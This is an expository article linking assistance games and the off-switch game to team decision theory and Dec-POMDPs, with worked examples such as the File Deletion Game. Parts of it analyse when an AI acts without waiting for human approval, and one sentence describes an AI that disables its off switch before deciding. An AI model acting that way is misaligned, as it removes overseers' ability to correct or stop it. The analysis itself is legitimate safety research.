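# Team decision theory and decentralized POMDPs as the formal frame for assistance games

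## Assistance games and the off-switch game

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI system that work on the same task and share one measure of success but have different information. The person knows what she wants, and the AI has to learn it from what she does. AI safety researchers use the model to think about the worry that engineers may give a capable system an objective that leaves out something people care about, and that the system will then pursue the objective as written. In an assistance game, the AI's payoff is the human's payoff, whatever that turns out to be, instead of a written objective of that kind.

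*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the model of the same name, usually shortened to CIRL. Alan Fern and colleagues had published a similar model two years earlier, but in theirs the human is part of the environment, while in CIRL she is a second decision-maker with her own policy. The underlying mathematics goes back to the 1950s, when the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner began to study teams, groups whose members want the same thing but act on different information, as the human and the AI do in an assistance game.

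### Policies, payoffs and equilibrium

A policy is a rule, fixed in advance, that gives an agent's action for each thing it may have observed, including cases that never come up. The expected payoff of a pair of policies is their average payoff over everything that might happen, weighted by probability.

An agent's best response is the policy that does best against the other agent's fixed policy. Two policies that are best responses to each other form a Nash equilibrium, so neither agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. A Nash equilibrium is often the most a theorist can ask for when the agents have different payoffs, but when they share one payoff, a theorist can ask for a team-optimal pair. A pair of policies is team-optimal if no other pair has a higher expected payoff. Such a pair is always a Nash equilibrium, because an agent who could improve on it alone would have found a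 better pair. But a Nash equilibrium need not be team-optimal, and even the off-switch game has one that isn't.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by these parts:

- a set S of states of the world
- a set of actions for the human, A_H, and another for the AI, A_A
- a rule T for the probability of the next state, given the present state and both actions
- a set Θ of payoff parameters, of which the true one, θ, describes what the human wants
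- one payoff function, R(s, a_H, a_A; θ), for both players
- a probability distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later payoffs count for less

A random draw from P₀ fixes the starting state and θ. The human sees θ and the AI does not, though both know P₀. In each round both see the current state, choose their actions and collect the same payoff, and the world moves to its next state. The human's policy can use θ and the whole history of play. The AI's policy can use only the history. Writing π_H and π_A for the two policies, the pair's expected payoff is

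J(π_H, π_A) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_H,t, a_A,t; θ) ],

where the sum runs over the rounds t = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a player build a house in the video game Minecraft when only the player can see the house in advance. The state is a grid of blocks and the players' positions and inventories. The parameter θ is the finished house, one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. A correct block earns the pair +1 and a wrong one −1, whoever places it. With the trained assistant's help, a simulated human builder made 158 block placements and removals instead of about 200, and the finished share of the house rose from 71% to 80%.

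Assistance games differ from inverse reinforcement learning in two ways. Roughly speaking, in inverse reinforcement learning the AI watches a person, infers her goals and adopts them as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that a robot that does this with someone making her morning coffee will end up wanting coffee itself. In an assistance game, the robot wants her to have coffee. She also knows the robot is there, so her policy can include acting less efficiently in order to show it something.

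Writers often use "assistance game" and "CIRL" as synonyms. In an interview with Daniel Filan for a podcast on AI risk, Dylan Hadfield-Menell used CIRL more strictly, for the simplest base case of a wider class. He also called assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool, and did not claim that building current systems as solutions to such games would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

### The off-switch game

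The same four authors then applied the model to shutdown. The setting in Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, is a single round. An AI has one action it could take, worth u to the human. The human knows u. The AI has only a probability distribution over it. The AI moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of u
- shut itself down, for a payoff of 0
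- wait, and let the human either permit the action (payoff u) or press the off switch (payoff 0)

A rational human who knows u permits the action when u is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. If the AI waits, the pair therefore receives max(u, 0), with an expected payoff of E[max(u, 0)]. Without the human, the AI must choose between acting and shutting down based on its average estimate of u, and the better choice has an expected payoff of max(E[u], 0).

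Waiting can never come out behind. Whatever u is, max(u, 0) is at least u and at least 0, so its average is at least E[u] and at least 0. The margin has a simple form too:

E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0) = min( E[max(u, 0)], E[max(−u, 0)] ).

The first term on the right is the gain from waiting rather than shutting down, because the human lets good actions go ahead. The second is the gain from waiting rather than acting, because the human stops bad actions. If the AI assigns nonzero probability to both u > 0 and u < 0, both terms are positive and waiting is strictly best.

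Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −20.

| Probability that u = +10 | Act | Shut down | Wait | Margin for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.2 |

Even when the AI is 99% sure that u is positive, it does better to wait, because it learns whether u is positive from the human's choice to switch it off or not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken this to a standard theorem of decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value to someone who can ignore it.

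The last column also shows how thin the margin gets, which matters once the human can make mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula for the value of waiting on a human who sometimes chooses wrongly. If she errs with probability e whatever u is, waiting in the 80% row earns 8 − 12e against 4 for acting, so the AI should still wait unless she errs more than a third of the time. In the 99% row, the AI should stop waiting once she errs more than about 2% of the time. *The Off-Switch Game* itself recognizes the problem, with the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which ought not to offer the toddler a big red off switch. Designers can't fix the problem by making the AI less sure of itself than the evidence warrants. In that paper's calculations, doing so strengthens the incentive to wait, but past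 a certain point it makes the AI less useful.

The game also has the bad equilibrium mentioned earlier. In the 80% row, if the human's policy is to press the switch whenever the AI waits, the AI's best response is to act without asking, for a payoff of 4. Since the AI never asks, the human can't raise the payoff by changing her policy alone. Each policy is therefore a best response to the other, even though the pair could have earned 8. The theorem rules this case out by assuming that the human would choose rationally if asked.

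### The hidden assumption

The argument requires the human to know u, which depends on both how much she would like each possible result and which result the action will actually produce. She can be the authority on the first without knowing much about the second. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) states that the original game "crucially assumes that H knows everything that A does", where H is the human and A is the AI. *The Off-Switch Game* notes in a footnote that the two may have different information about the world, but the case it describes is one where the AI lacks some fact that the human has. People worry about shutdown mostly in connection with very capable systems, which are the most likely to know things their supervisors do not.

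*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. The robot's sensors can detect whether the shelf bracket is sound. The floor operator cannot see the bracket, but she knows how she weighs speed against accidents, which the robot does not. She values the grab at +430 on average if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is failing, and she puts the chance of a failing bracket at 30%. Her expected value for the grab is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so she lets the robot go ahead.

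If the robot refers every case to her, she approves them all, and the arrangement earns 49. Her rationality does not help, because she has no evidence about whether the bracket is sound. A robot that went ahead on sound brackets and stopped on failing ones would earn this operator 0.7 × 430 = 301, but the robot cannot be sure that it is working for her rather than for an operator with other priorities.

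Now suppose the two have agreed that the robot will ask only when it has found a fault. She can infer from a request that the bracket is failing, so she halts the grab. Her preferences and eyesight are the same as before, but her best response to a request has reversed because the robot's policy changed. The robot's best policy also depends on hers. If she approves every request, asking is pointless, and in Tong's version it also lowers the payoff. So someone has to choose the two policies together, by the pair's expected payoff, instead of working out what a rational human would do and then fitting the AI's policy to that. This is a team problem in Marschak and Radner's sense. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) adopts this vocabulary, describing solving an assistance game as finding a "team strategy".

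### The general form: Dec-POMDPs

The decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, is computer scientists' standard model for team problems that run over many steps. In a Markov decision process, one agent sees the state of the world, acts and collects a payoff, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action. In a partially observable one, the agent gets an observation that may reveal only part of the state. "Decentralized" means that several agents each have their own observations and do not automatically pool them. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman defined the model in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first published in 2000) and proved that finding the best joint policy is extremely hard in general.

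The table follows the ten-part form in *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (2021), where h is the horizon. The right-hand column shows how an assistance game fits this form when both players may have private information.

| Part | Meaning | In an assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| I | the agents | the human and the AI |
| S | the possible states | pairs (s, θ): the state of the world with the payoff parameter attached |
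| A | a set of actions for each agent | A_H and A_A |
| Ω | a set of possible observations for each agent | the human's include θ, the AI's do not |
| T | probability of the next state, given the state and all actions | changes s, leaves θ alone |
| O | probability of each combination of observations, given the actions and the new state | who learns what, and when |
| R | one payoff for the whole team | R(s, a_H, a_A; θ) |
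| b₀ | probabilities of the starting states | P₀ |
| h | number of steps | one round or many |
| γ | discount factor | the same |

An assistance game can be written as a Dec-POMDP by including θ in the state, so that what the human wants becomes one more fact about the world that is hidden from the AI. Because observations in a Dec-POMDP arrive after an action, the game also needs a dummy opening step to let the human observe θ before she does anything. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines the general assistance game as a two-player Dec-POMDP. Conversely, any two-agent Dec-POMDP is an assistance game in which θ has only one possible value.

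The original off-switch game uses little of this formalism. The state is u, the AI observes nothing before it moves, and the human observes u and whether the AI has waited. Garber and colleagues study a version in which the AI has an observation of its own and the human sees only part of what determines u. In that version, an AI following its part of a team-optimal pair of policies sometimes acts without asking the human, even if the human is perfectly rational. CIRL is intermediate in generality. Both players see the whole state of the world and θ is the only private information, which makes CIRL much easier to solve than the general case. Other tasks use more of the formalism. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a human and a robot build one structure together, each with a private view of the target, and each turn allows both a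 physical action and a message.

A policy in a Dec-POMDP maps an agent's own history of observations to an action. A solution is a joint policy with the highest expected payoff, and there may be several. For example, asking could mean "I have found a fault" under one convention and "all clear" under another. Two agents who follow different conventions can do badly, even though either convention would have worked if they had shared it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal pair of policies as the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human observes θ. They left it to later work to explain how a real human and a real machine would reach such an agreement.

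## Marschak and Radner's theory of teams

The idea of fixing everyone's policy before anyone has observed anything goes back to Jacob Marschak, who in the early 1950s was looking for a theory of organizations. Arrow (1991) recounts in *Jacob Marschak*, a memoir of a former colleague, that Marschak's work on the value of information to a decision-maker led him to consider the limits on how much people in an organization can tell each other. Game theory already covered players who differ in their goals and information. Marschak simplified it by giving everyone the same goal and the same prior beliefs.

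In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) described the team as a "particularly simple form of organization" and studied it as a first step toward harder ones. His student Roy Radner proved the main theorem in *Team Decision Problems*, published in a statistics journal in 1962. A 1955 discussion paper by Radner and Marschak has the same title. Marschak and Radner set out the whole theory in their 1972 book, *Economic Theory of Teams*.

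*Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (Arrow, 1982) explains why economists wanted such a theory by pointing to an inconsistency in earlier work on planning. Economists justified decentralization by the cost of communication, since otherwise everyone could send everything they know to one office and let it compute the answer. Yet they mostly looked for procedures that reach the same allocation a fully informed office would have chosen. If communication is costly, the best allocation should usually be different. Marschak took the channels of communication as fixed and asked how well the members could do with what each of them would know.

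### The static team

With two members, a static team has these parts:

- a state s, which occurs with probability p(s)
- an observation for each member, y₁ = η₁(s) and y₂ = η₂(s)
- an action for each member, a₁ and a₂
- one payoff for both, u(s, a₁, a₂)

The functions η₁ and η₂ are the information structure. Member i's policy πᵢ turns each possible observation into an action, aᵢ = πᵢ(yᵢ), and the expected payoff of a policy pair is

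J(π₁, π₂) = E[ u(s, π₁(y₁), π₂(y₂)) ].

Suppose two ticket offices sell seats on the same flight, and each sees only its own customers. The state is the demand at both offices, each office observes its own demand, and its action is how many seats to sell. The payoff is the airline's revenue minus the cost of turning passengers away at the gate. Neither office can tell whether the flight is overbooked, but the airline can still choose a pair of sales rules that does well on average. Airline reservations were one of the theory's few early uses. Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, found only two regularly cited papers on applications, one on reservations and one on a sales organization.

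A team is static when each observation depends only on the state. If one office's sales changed what the other office saw, the team would be dynamic, and much of what follows could fail, as the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen showed with a counterexample.

The members also have to agree on the probabilities p(s). Varaiya calls this agreement crucial and notes that the theory cannot express problems that arise from differing expectations. A human and an AI who want the same thing but disagree about how likely a bracket is to fail are not a team in this sense, because they would rank policy pairs differently.

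### Person-by-person optimality

Person-by-person optimality is team theorists' name for a Nash equilibrium. For a policy pair (π₁*, π₂*), the conditions are

J(π₁*, π₂*) ≥ J(π₁, π₂*) for every policy π₁, and

J(π₁*, π₂*) ≥ J(π₁*, π₂) for every policy π₂.

Team optimality requires the stronger condition J(π₁*, π₂*) ≥ J(π₁, π₂) for every π₁ and π₂, including pairs in which both policies differ.

In a static team, a member can check her own line one observation at a time. What she does after seeing one thing has no effect on what she should do after seeing another. So her policy is a best response if, for each y₁ she might see, the action π₁*(y₁) maximizes

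E[ u(s, a₁, π₂*(y₂)) | y₁ ].

The bar means "given". She averages over the states that are still possible after she has seen y₁, and over the observations and hence the actions of her teammate in those states. If actions are real numbers and the payoff is smooth, her expected payoff must be flat at the best action:

E[ ∂u/∂a₁ (s, π₁*(y₁), π₂*(y₂)) | y₁ ] = 0.

The same holds for the other member, with 1 and 2 swapped. In *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, Yüksel and Saldi (2016) call a joint policy stationary if it satisfies all these equations.

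These conditions suggest a search that fixes one member's policy, finds the other's best response, then swaps the roles and repeats until neither member can improve. Each change raises the payoff, so with finitely many policies the search must stop, and it stops at a person-by-person optimal pair. As in the off-switch game, though, that pair may not be team-optimal. Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, call person-by-person optimality necessary but not sufficient.

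### Radner's theorem

Radner found a large class of teams in which it is sufficient. Ui (2008), in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*, restates the result in modern terms. For two members whose actions can be any real numbers, the assumptions are:

- the team is static
- in almost every state, the payoff u is differentiable and concave in the two actions taken together
- the expected payoff has a finite upper limit
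- small changes to the policies in question leave the expected payoff finite (Radner's "local finiteness")

Under these assumptions, every stationary policy pair is team-optimal. If u is strictly concave, there is only one such pair.

A function is concave if its graph never rises above any of its tangent planes, like a hill with a single summit and no hollows. The proof uses that property directly. Let π* be a stationary pair and π any other pair. In every state, concavity gives

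u(s, π(y)) ≤ u(s, π*(y)) + Σᵢ ∂u/∂aᵢ (s, π*(y)) · (πᵢ(yᵢ) − πᵢ*(yᵢ)).

The sum has one term per member, which is the slope of the payoff in that member's action times the change in that action. We then average both sides. For member 1's term, we first average over the states in which she sees a particular y₁. Her change of action is constant across those states, because her old and new policies depend only on y₁, and the slope averages to zero because π* is stationary. Her term therefore vanishes, and member 2's vanishes for the same reason, which leaves J(π) ≤ J(π*).

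The argument turns a change of both policies into a sum of two separate changes, neither of which helps. The payoff must be differentiable, because at a kink the effect of a joint change need not be the sum of the separate effects. The team must also be static, because otherwise a new policy for member 1 would alter what member 2 sees, and the two sides of the inequality would involve different observations. The finiteness conditions ensure that the averages exist. Ui notes that local finiteness is hard to verify, and that Krainak, Speyer and Marcus replaced it in 1982 with a condition that is sometimes easier to check.

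### A quadratic example with numbers

Radner's best-known special case has a quadratic payoff and Gaussian observations. If the quadratic part is strictly concave with fixed coefficients, the team-optimal policies are linear, meaning that each member's action is a fixed weighted sum of her observations plus a constant. Ui works out a family of two-member cases, one of which is small enough to do by hand.

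Two plant managers at one firm each decide how far to move output above or below its usual level. Demand is θ above normal, where θ has mean 0 and variance 1. Manager i sees only a noisy reading yᵢ = θ + εᵢ, and the two errors are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The firm's payoff is

u = 2θ(a₁ + a₂) − a₁² − a₂² + a₁a₂.

The squares are the cost of moving output, and the last term makes it worthwhile for the plants to move in the same direction. Setting the slope of manager 1's expected payoff to zero gives

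a₁ = E[θ | y₁] + ½ E[a₂ | y₁].

Since a reading is half signal and half noise, her best estimate of demand is E[θ | y₁] = y₁/2. Her best estimate of the other manager's reading is also y₁/2, because the two readings have only θ in common. Now try a linear rule with the same weight for both, aᵢ = b·yᵢ. The equation becomes

b = ½ + b/4, so b = 2/3.

Each manager should adjust output by two-thirds of her reading. The payoff is strictly concave, so by Radner's theorem no other pair of policies, however complicated, does as well.

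Improving one policy at a time also converges to a weight of 2/3. A manager who expects the other plant not to adjust should use a weight of 1/2. The best response to 1/2 is 5/8, the best response to 5/8 is 21/32, and each further step removes three-quarters of the remaining distance. The expected payoff is 1.25 if both managers use 1/2 and 1.33 if both use 2/3.

The assumption that the payoff is concave in both actions *together* matters. If the last term were 3a₁a₂, each manager's own problem would be as well behaved as before, and the same calculation would give b = 2. The rule "move by twice your reading" would then be a best response to itself, with an expected payoff of 4. But if both managers ignored their readings and moved output by the same number t, they would earn t² on average, which has no upper limit. Using the doubling rule is therefore person-by-person optimal for the two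 managers but not team-optimal.

Varaiya was not very impressed by theorems of this kind and called them "of mild interest only". He thought it more useful to compare information structures. The plant managers' problem, in its original form, shows what such a comparison looks like:

| What the managers see | Best policy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Each her own reading | 2/3 of the reading | 1.33 |
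| Both the same single reading | the reading itself | 2 |
| Both see both readings | 2/3 of the sum of the readings | 2.67 |
| Demand itself | twice the demand | 4 |

The first two rows show that the firm earns more when both managers look at the same reading than when they look at independent ones, even though two independent readings contain more information about demand. A shared reading lets each manager know exactly what the other will do, which here is worth more than the extra information. If the last term of the payoff is −a₁a₂ instead, so that the plants interfere with each other, the order reverses, with separate readings earning 0.80 and a shared one 0.67. Ui credits the general rule to Crémer, who showed in 1990 that shared knowledge is better for such a team exactly when the members' actions reinforce each other.

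### Where local improvement gets stuck

Many decisions are not a matter of degree. Suppose two members each choose A or B, without observing anything, and receive this payoff:

| | Member 2 chooses A | Member 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Member 1 chooses A** | 2 | 0 |
| **Member 1 chooses B** | 0 | 1 |

Both choosing A is team-optimal, but both choosing B is person-by-person optimal, since a member who switches alone lowers the payoff from 1 to 0. Somebody who starts from B and improves one policy at a time will therefore stop immediately, with half the best possible payoff. The failure occurs even though there is no uncertainty about the world and both members know the goal.

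One might hope to make the problem smooth by letting the members randomize. If they choose A with probabilities p and q, independently, the expected payoff is

J = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

This is differentiable but not concave. If both members start from B and raise their probability of choosing A by the same amount, the expected payoff falls from 1 to 0.83 at 10% each and to 0.67 at one-third. It then rises, but doesn't get back to 1 until they reach two-thirds. The team can also get stuck at one-third, because the slopes are zero there and neither member can gain by changing alone. Small joint changes therefore don't help a team out of B any more than individual ones do. To do better than B, the members have to switch together and go past two-thirds.

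The off-switch game has a bad equilibrium in which the human would always press the switch, so the AI never waits for her decision. This equilibrium is weaker than the one in the A/B game. Because the AI never waits, the human's policy doesn't affect the payoff, and she loses nothing by adopting a better one. If the AI even occasionally waited by accident, she would have a reason to change. In the A/B game, a member who chooses B has no reason to change unless the other chooses A more than a third of the time.

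Even with continuous actions and a concave payoff, person-by-person optimality does not guarantee an optimal team policy, as Arrow's model of resource managers shows. Each manager has a stock of one resource, knows only her own stock, and decides how much to send to a joint product. One unit of the product takes one unit of every resource, so output equals the smallest contribution. Whatever a manager keeps back has a fixed value per unit in another use. Arrow shows that the best policy is for each manager to send her whole stock up to a cap that is the same for everyone.

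Suppose two managers have independent stocks, each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and a unit kept back is worth 0.25. If one manager sends nothing, the other should also send nothing, because her contribution would be wasted. If one uses a cap of 0.3, the other should too, because each unit up to 0.3 is likely enough to be matched to be worth sending, and units beyond 0.3 are never matched. Every shared cap from 0 to 0.75 is person-by-person optimal, but only 0.5 is team-optimal, with an expected payoff of 0.354 against 0.25 for sending nothing. (Managers who knew both stocks could earn 0.417.) The payoff has a kink wherever the two contributions are equal, because one more unit from both managers produces a unit of output, while one more from either alone produces nothing. This kink puts the payoff outside Radner's theorem even though it is concave. Arrow uses best responses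 only to find the form of the policies, and then chooses the common cap for all the managers at once.

Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, think this is the real difficulty in team problems. They write that finding a person-by-person optimal joint policy may be fairly easy, but outside the concave case "there is no simple criterion" for deciding whether it is also team-optimal. They add that continuous problems can have several person-by-person optima too, so the difficulty doesn't come from making an easy continuous problem discrete. One can solve the A/B game by comparing all four pairs of choices, but for larger discrete teams the general problem is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

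Radner's theorem doesn't cover the off-switch game, because the choices are discrete and the human observes whether the AI has waited. So even when a human and an AI agree completely about the goal and have each adapted to the other, the theorem doesn't guarantee that they have found the best pair of policies.

### Teams and principal-agent theory

Most economists who study organizations focus on conflicts of interest. In principal-agent theory, an employer (the principal) depends on an employee (the agent) who has his own goals and often knows things the employer does not. The problem is to design pay so that he serves her interests. As Groves (1973) points out in *Incentives in Teams*, this problem does not arise in team theory, because the members of a team have no conflict of interest. Ui reports that principal-agent theory dominated the field for more than a decade while team theory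 saw little use, and that economists later returned to team theory for questions about organizations that principal-agent theory didn't seem to answer well.

Groves asks how the head of an organization could get self-interested employees to behave like a team. One scheme pays a wage only to employees who follow the right policy. This requires the head to know what every employee did and should have done, and if she knew that, she would have little need for their information. Another scheme gives each employee a fixed salary plus a share of the organization's payoff. It requires much less knowledge and gives every employee a reason to want a high payoff. In a conglomerate, where managers earn their own unit's profit, a manager may do better by sending false reports to headquarters. Groves constructs pay rules that make accurate reports worthwhile without requiring headquarters to know anything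 more than it already knows.

Conflicting goals also change the value of information. Free information can't hurt a team that chooses its policies well, for the same reason that waiting can't hurt in the original off-switch game. Ui notes that when goals differ, more information can leave the players worse off, since each may use it in ways that hurt the others.

Profit-sharing removes the conflict but not the coordination problem. If each member of the A/B game gets a tenth of the payoff, both choosing B is still an equilibrium, because a member who switches alone loses her tenth of 1. Groves counts a pay scheme as optimal if the best joint policy is an equilibrium under it, so an optimal scheme can also have worse equilibria.

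Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, set incentives aside and imagine an engineer who programs a set of computers to run a firm's plants and distribute its supplies, with limited capacity for messages between them. In their quadratic model, the computer in charge of supplies sends each plant a price, and each plant replies with the quantity it would order at that price. This single exchange earns as much on average as one in which the plants send all their information about their own production. As the number of plants grows, the loss compared with complete communication among all of them becomes a negligible share of what communication is worth. The engineer can get these results because she writes every policy and can change them all at once, whereas in an assistance game she writes only the AI's policy.

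## The off-switch game with private information as a team problem

In the original off-switch game, the human already knows whether the action is good, so the AI has nothing to tell her. Garber and colleagues introduced the partially observable off-switch game (PO-OSG), in which the human and the AI each have a private observation. The smallest versions can be solved by hand, and they show why the best pair of policies sometimes has the AI act without asking.

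### The game as a static team

Chance draws a state s from a probability distribution that both agents know. The human then observes o_H and the AI observes o_A, with probabilities that depend on s. The state includes the human's preferences, which she observes. They then play as in the original game, with the AI moving first. Both receive u_a(s) if the action goes ahead and u_o(s) if it doesn't, and asking permission does not reduce either payoff.

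Played in this order the game looks dynamic, because the human learns that the AI has waited, which depends on the AI's policy. But she only has a choice to make if the AI waits. She can therefore settle in advance, for each o_H, what she would do if asked, and her decision makes no difference if the AI doesn't ask. So both agents can write down their choices at the same moment, each looking only at a private observation, and collect

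U(s, a_A, a_H) = u_a(s) if the AI acts, or if it waits and the human permits; u_o(s) otherwise.

This is a static team in which one member has three actions and the other has two. In Tong's warehouse game, the robot and the operator choose simultaneously from the start, and the operator's willingness to step in likewise has no effect unless the robot asks.

The human loses no information in the rewriting. Her choice affects the payoff only in states where the AI waits, so only those states count when she works out her best response. After seeing o_H she should permit the action if

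E[ u_a(s) − u_o(s) | o_H, the AI waits ] > 0.

The AI's policy enters this condition because it determines when the AI waits.

The rewriting removes one of the two features that kept the off-switch game outside Radner's theorem, because neither agent now observes the other's choice. The choices are still discrete, so the sure way to find the best pair of policies is to compare every pair, which is feasible only in small games because the problem is NP-complete. Only deterministic policies need comparing, because when the other agent's policy is fixed, a randomized policy's expected payoff is an average of the deterministic policies' expected payoffs, and at least one of those is as high as the average.

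### The File Deletion Game

Garber and colleagues' main example is the File Deletion Game. A human wants to delete some files with an AI's help. Her operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only she knows which. The AI obtains some code from another agent and checks it. It finds either legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code earns:

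| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

Working code earns more on version 2.0 because that version is faster. Modern code crashes a version 1.0 computer, while legacy code on version 2.0 fails gracefully and leaves the files in place. Not running the code earns 0.

The AI has three actions for each of two code types, which makes 9 policies. The human has two answers for each of two versions, which makes 4. That gives 36 policy pairs, but there is no need to list them all, because once the human's policy is fixed, the AI can choose its best action for each code type separately. The table gives the average payoff of each action for each code type, with shutting down always earning 0.

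| If asked, the human permits on | Legacy: run | Legacy: wait | Modern: run | Modern: wait | Best the pair can earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both versions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| version 1.0 only | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | −2.5 | 0.75 |
| version 2.0 only | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | **1.75** |
| neither | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last column averages the best legacy entry and the best modern entry, counting shutdown as 0. Only one pair of policies reaches the maximum of 1.75. In that pair, the human gives permission only on version 2.0, and the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits on modern code.

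If the AI always waits, the human's best policy is the same. She refuses on version 1.0, where unknown code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, and permits on version 2.0, where it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2. The pair's expected payoff is then 1. If the AI never waits, the expected payoff is at most 0.5. Someone who saw both the version and the code would run only code that works, for an expected payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

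The AI can do better by running legacy code without asking, even when asking carries no penalty, because waiting doesn't tell the human which code the AI has. If the AI always waits, a human with version 1.0 has to give the same answer for legacy code, which would delete her files as she wants, and modern code, which would crash her computer. She refuses, and the files stay. If the AI runs legacy code itself, the files get deleted. On version 2.0, legacy code runs and fails whether or not the AI waits, so the whole gain of 0.75 comes from running it on version 1.0.

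The AI in this game knows all four payoffs, so it knows exactly what the human wants. In a footnote in the original off-switch game paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention the idea that an AI with exact knowledge of the human's payoff function would need no off switch. This AI still needs the human for modern code, because it doesn't know which version she has.

### What waiting tells the human

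In the team-optimal pair, the AI waits only on modern code, so a human who knows the AI's policy can infer from a request that the code is modern. Her probability that it is modern rises from 50% to 100%. The value of permitting falls from −1 to −5 on version 1.0 and rises from 2 to 5 on version 2.0. Garber and colleagues describe waiting as implicit communication that can give the human one bit of information about what the AI has seen.

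In this game she would give the same answers without the inference, since −1 and −5 both call for a refusal and 2 and 5 both call for permission. The inference would change her answers if the AI instead waited only on legacy code and shut itself down on modern code. A human with version 1.0 should then permit, because a request would mean that the code will work on her computer. This pair of policies earns 0.75 and is one of the game's worse equilibria.

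Tong's warehouse example, in which a request leads the operator to halt a grab she would otherwise approve, shows how much the inference can be worth. Each request reduces the payoff by 100. The robot thinks it is equally likely to be working for this operator, who would lose 840 from a grab on a failing bracket, or for someone who would want the grab anyway. When the bracket is failing, a request therefore gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average. The robot should ask as long as the chance that it is working for her is above 100/840, or about 12%. This threshold doesn't depend on the probability that a bracket is failing, because she learns from the request that it is.

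### Who can decide alone

Garber and colleagues call the AI's observation redundant if it adds no information about the state beyond the human's observation, meaning that o_A is independent of s given o_H. They prove that in this case some team-optimal pair has the AI always wait. If the human's observation is instead redundant given the AI's, some team-optimal pair has the AI never wait.

The argument for the first half starts with an AI whose observation is an exact copy of the human's. The human can make any decision the AI would have made from that observation by permitting or refusing the action, so the AI loses nothing by always waiting. Replacing the exact copy with a noisy one can't raise the best possible payoff. Always waiting doesn't use the AI's observation, so it earns as much as before and is still optimal.

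The original off-switch game is a special case in which the AI observes nothing. Under the general result, the human can make every decision even if she is quite unsure what the action will do, provided that the AI has no relevant information that she lacks.

An AI that knows everything the human knows, including what she wants, never has to ask her. In the original game, the AI loses its reason to wait for the human if it can get her information elsewhere. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, describes an AI that disables its off switch, learns what it needs from another source, and only then decides.

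Between these two extremes, one might expect the AI to wait more as the human learns more. Garber and colleagues show that it can wait less. In a variant of the File Deletion Game there are three versions and two types of code, A and B, and all six combinations are equally likely:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

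If the human sees only the first digit of her version number, she should permit on 2 and refuse on 1, and the AI should always wait. The pair earns 1. If she sees the full number, she can also permit on version 1.1, which is right for type B code but wrong for type A. The AI should then wait only on type B and run type A without asking, so giving her more information about her computer makes the AI ask her less often. The pair now earns 1.33.

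Taking information away from the AI can have the same effect. In another example, an AI offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code, but may introduce new ones. If the programmer is a novice, the attempt is worth 2, 3 or 4, depending on whether there are few, some or many bugs. If she is an expert, it is worth −4, −1 or 2. She knows her own skill and the AI knows the number of bugs. If the AI can distinguish all three levels, it should wait when there are few or some bugs and act when there are many. If it can't distinguish some from many, it should wait only when there are few, and the average payoff falls from 1.83 to 1.67. So a designer who withholds information from an AI to make it more deferential may make it both less deferential and less useful.

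### The value of better information

The average payoff of the team-optimal pair responds more predictably to changes in information than the amount of waiting does. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that, for a single decision-maker, one source of information is at least as good as another in every decision problem exactly when the second is a noisy version of the first. Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010) extended this result to teams in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, and Garber and colleagues apply their theorem to the PO-OSG.

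One information structure is more informative than another if the second is a noisy version of the first, meaning that adding noise to each member's observation separately turns the first into the second. The noise may also depend on a shared random number that is independent of the state, such as the result of a public coin toss. The theorem is that one structure is more informative than another in this sense if and only if its team-optimal payoff is at least as high for every payoff function and every prior.

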